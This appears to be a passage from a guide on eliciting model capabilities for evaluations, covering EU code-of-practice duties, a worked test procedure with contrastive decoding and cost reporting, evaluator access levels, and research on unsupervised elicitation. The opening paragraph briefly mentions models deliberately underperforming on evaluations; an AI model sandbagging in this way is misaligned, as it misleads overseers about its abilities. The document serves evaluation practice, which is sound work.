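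The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation in their full risk assessments, for example by adapting how much compute the model can use while answering. Their elicitation must at least match what people likely to misuse the model could achieve. They must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, since a low score from such a model is poor evidence that it lacks an ability.

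Developers differ in what they disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight of them against the code's requirements. It lists disclosures such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results for five attempts per task in tests of weapons-related knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evaluations of AI agents' reliability as limited and lacking standardisation, so scores from different developers remain hard to compare.

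### A test order, with an example

This guidance is not specific to decoding, but it fits the experiments in earlier sections. Suppose a company wants a model to summarise customers' complaints without naming the customers, but the model keeps using their names. The evaluator has 400 complaints. A script can check for names, but an empty summary would pass, so a summary counts as correct only if a person also finds it accurate.

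The evaluator first divides the complaints into three sets. The Network suggests two to five items for a first look, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, with no overlap. Here that could mean 4, 296 and 100 complaints. Nobody looks at the 100 test complaints until every choice is final.

An evaluator should measure the default failure rate. With the company's usual settings and one answer per complaint, the model gets 36 of the 296 tuning complaints right, a failure rate of 88%.

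The evaluator takes 50 of those complaints and samples 100 answers to each. At least one answer is right for 35 complaints, and none is right for the other 15. The model may still be able to answer those 15 correctly, because zero successes in 100 independent samples still allow a true success rate of about 3%. If the true rate for a complaint were 1%, all 100 answers would be wrong 37% of the time.

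This works only if the samples are independent. A hundred runs at temperature zero mostly repeat the same answer, although the Network notes that outputs can still vary, for instance because of how a provider groups requests.

An evaluator should check whether the instruction changes the model's token probabilities. Suppose a model is asked to write summaries "without the customer's name", and many of them begin "Complaint from". Without the instruction, the next token is "Maria" with a probability of 0.97 and "a" (as in "a customer") with a probability of 0.03. With the instruction, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. The instruction has lowered the odds in favour of the name from about 32 to 1 to 4 to 1, but the name is still the more likely token. To test whether the meaning of the instruction caused the change, the evaluator also tries "with the customer's name" in its place. If the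 name becomes less likely under that wording too, something other than the meaning is at work. If neither wording changes the odds, rewording the prompt is a better next step than contrastive decoding.

**The evaluator should try a general decoding change, chosen on separate tasks.** Contrastive decoding suits this failure. At g = 2, it divides the odds by 8 again, bringing them to 1 to 2, so greedy decoding now picks "a". The evaluator should choose g using other instructions, such as leaving out the product or the date, rather than by seeing which value removes the most names. A setting that works on instructions it was not chosen for is less likely to contain a hidden answer to this one. Suppose this leads to g = 2, and the model gets 58 of the 100 untouched complaints right, compared with 11 under the usual settings. The 95% intervals are about 48 to 67% and 6 to 19%, so chance cannot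 explain the difference.

Choosing the decoder by its score on the final test would bias this comparison. If 20 decoders all have a true success rate of 50% and their scores vary independently, the best of them will score about 59% on a 100-task test, on average. An evaluator who published only that decoder's score would be reporting a nine-point improvement that came from luck. The Network calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. METR suggests checking whether the score on the practice tasks is much higher than on the final test.

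**An evaluator should run the same procedure on a weaker model.** If the weaker model goes from 4 right answers to 9 with the same decoder, the decoder alone cannot explain most of the stronger model's gain. If it goes from 4 to 55, the result is little evidence about the stronger model in particular. A mask that blocks the customer's name would be an extreme case, since it would make any model leave the name out. On tests with few possible answers, the evaluator also needs the chance baseline. METR recommends running the whole evaluation on a familiar reference model too, to check whether its score is about what it should be.

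**Evaluators should report the cost.** AISI describes Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an ordinary summary costs one cent and the contrastive decoder doubles that, the 100 ordinary summaries cost 9 cents per right answer and the contrastive ones about 3.4 cents. These figures leave out the cost of the search, which included $50 for the 5,000 samples, and the time people spent reading summaries.

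Cost per success usually falls at first as the token budget grows, because very short runs hardly ever succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong failed runs. AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget, which is sensible for a company that wants cheap summaries. But that budget is too small for an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities, because the success rate can keep rising beyond that point. Even at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

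The evaluator should publish all four scores (11% and 58% for the main model, 4% and 9% for the weaker one), the settings, the number of samples and the cost. Someone who reads only "58%" cannot tell whether it is the performance a customer would get or the best result a specialist could obtain.

### Who can run these tests

An outside evaluator may be able to do only part of this, depending on what the developer's interface provides.

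| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Finished answers only | Failure rates, repeated sampling, filtering, majority votes |
| Temperature and truncation settings | Checking how far results depend on random sampling |
| Probabilities of a few top tokens | Answer confidence, and a partial view of the instruction's effect |
| All next-token distributions, with control of each token | Masks, contrastive decoding, power sampling |
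| The weights themselves | All of the above, plus steering, probes and further training |

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict these controls for some of their models. Users of those models can still draw 100 answers at the default temperature, so they can carry out the first two steps of the test order.

They can also roughly check whether an instruction has any effect by counting how often outputs comply with and without it. If 2% of summaries leave out the name without the instruction and 12% do with it, the instruction clearly has an effect. But counting misses changes in very small probabilities. If an instruction raised the chance of the right answer from one in a million to one in 50,000, it would appear to have no effect, although someone who could read the probabilities would see that the answer had become 20 times as likely.

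Holders of open weights can run every test in the table, but they have to be careful about how they run the model. The Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one stores the weights at lower precision or accepts shorter texts. An incorrect conversation format can also impair performance. The Network advises running a few exploratory items first and comparing the results with published scores. A large gap may come from a faulty set-up, and an evaluator who missed the fault could mistake the improvement from fixing it for evidence of a latent ability.

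For the most advanced closed models, only the developer and the evaluators it admits can run tests that need more access than ordinary users get. The EU code requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, as appropriate, to raw output scores, activations and a version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The European Commission's text describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Signatories must also give independent outside evaluators adequate access, but they can go without such evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

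### When nobody can check the answers

Every step of the test order requires someone to know which answers are right. Often no one does for the tasks where people most want a model's help, and the Ancient Greek exercise showed how ordinary methods can fail there. Canavan and colleagues tested two families of alternatives. In unsupervised elicitation, the researcher has only unlabelled examples and looks for answers that are consistent with each other. One such method trains a linear probe to give confident and opposite scores to a claim followed by "Yes" and the same claim followed by "No". In easy-to-hard generalisation, the researcher trains on simple questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and hopes the result carries over to hard ones.

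As an earlier section described, these methods can pick up on a distracting feature, such as political leaning, instead of truth. Unbalanced data is another difficulty, because several unsupervised methods work best with equal numbers of each kind of example. Someone looking for malicious computer commands may have a collection in which 99% or even all of the examples are harmless. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods did poorly on such commands even with a balanced set, partly because they picked up on features such as length. They often did worse still with an unbalanced set.

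Some questions also have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions, hoping for high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the opinions. Many methods assigned the opinions equal or higher confidence, and one marked every liberal statement as correct. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some methods just learned to tell mathematics from politics. Still, several decoders in this field use confidence to choose an answer, and here confidence did not separate questions with answers from questions without them.

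The researchers hoped to improve the results in two ways. One was to train a probe on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones together, so that the easy ones would steer it away from irrelevant features. The other was to combine several probes in case at least one tracked the truth. One combination avoided being misled by political leaning in a set of factual claims, but not by the distracting feature in a set of online comments. No method reliably did well on all three challenges.

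The published scores may even overstate how well some of the methods work. An unsupervised probe can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that gave the better score, which takes one bit of information from the answer key that a user without the key would not have.

The researchers worry most that such failures can go unnoticed. A method may do well on school mathematics, where anyone can look up the answers, and then fail on the real task. They recommend testing on sets that contain the difficulties of the intended use. An evaluator with a new decoder would therefore try it on questions with known answers but with misleading cues, lopsided examples and some unanswerable questions mixed in. A good result would still leave a gap between the test and the real task, and the evaluator should report the two separately.
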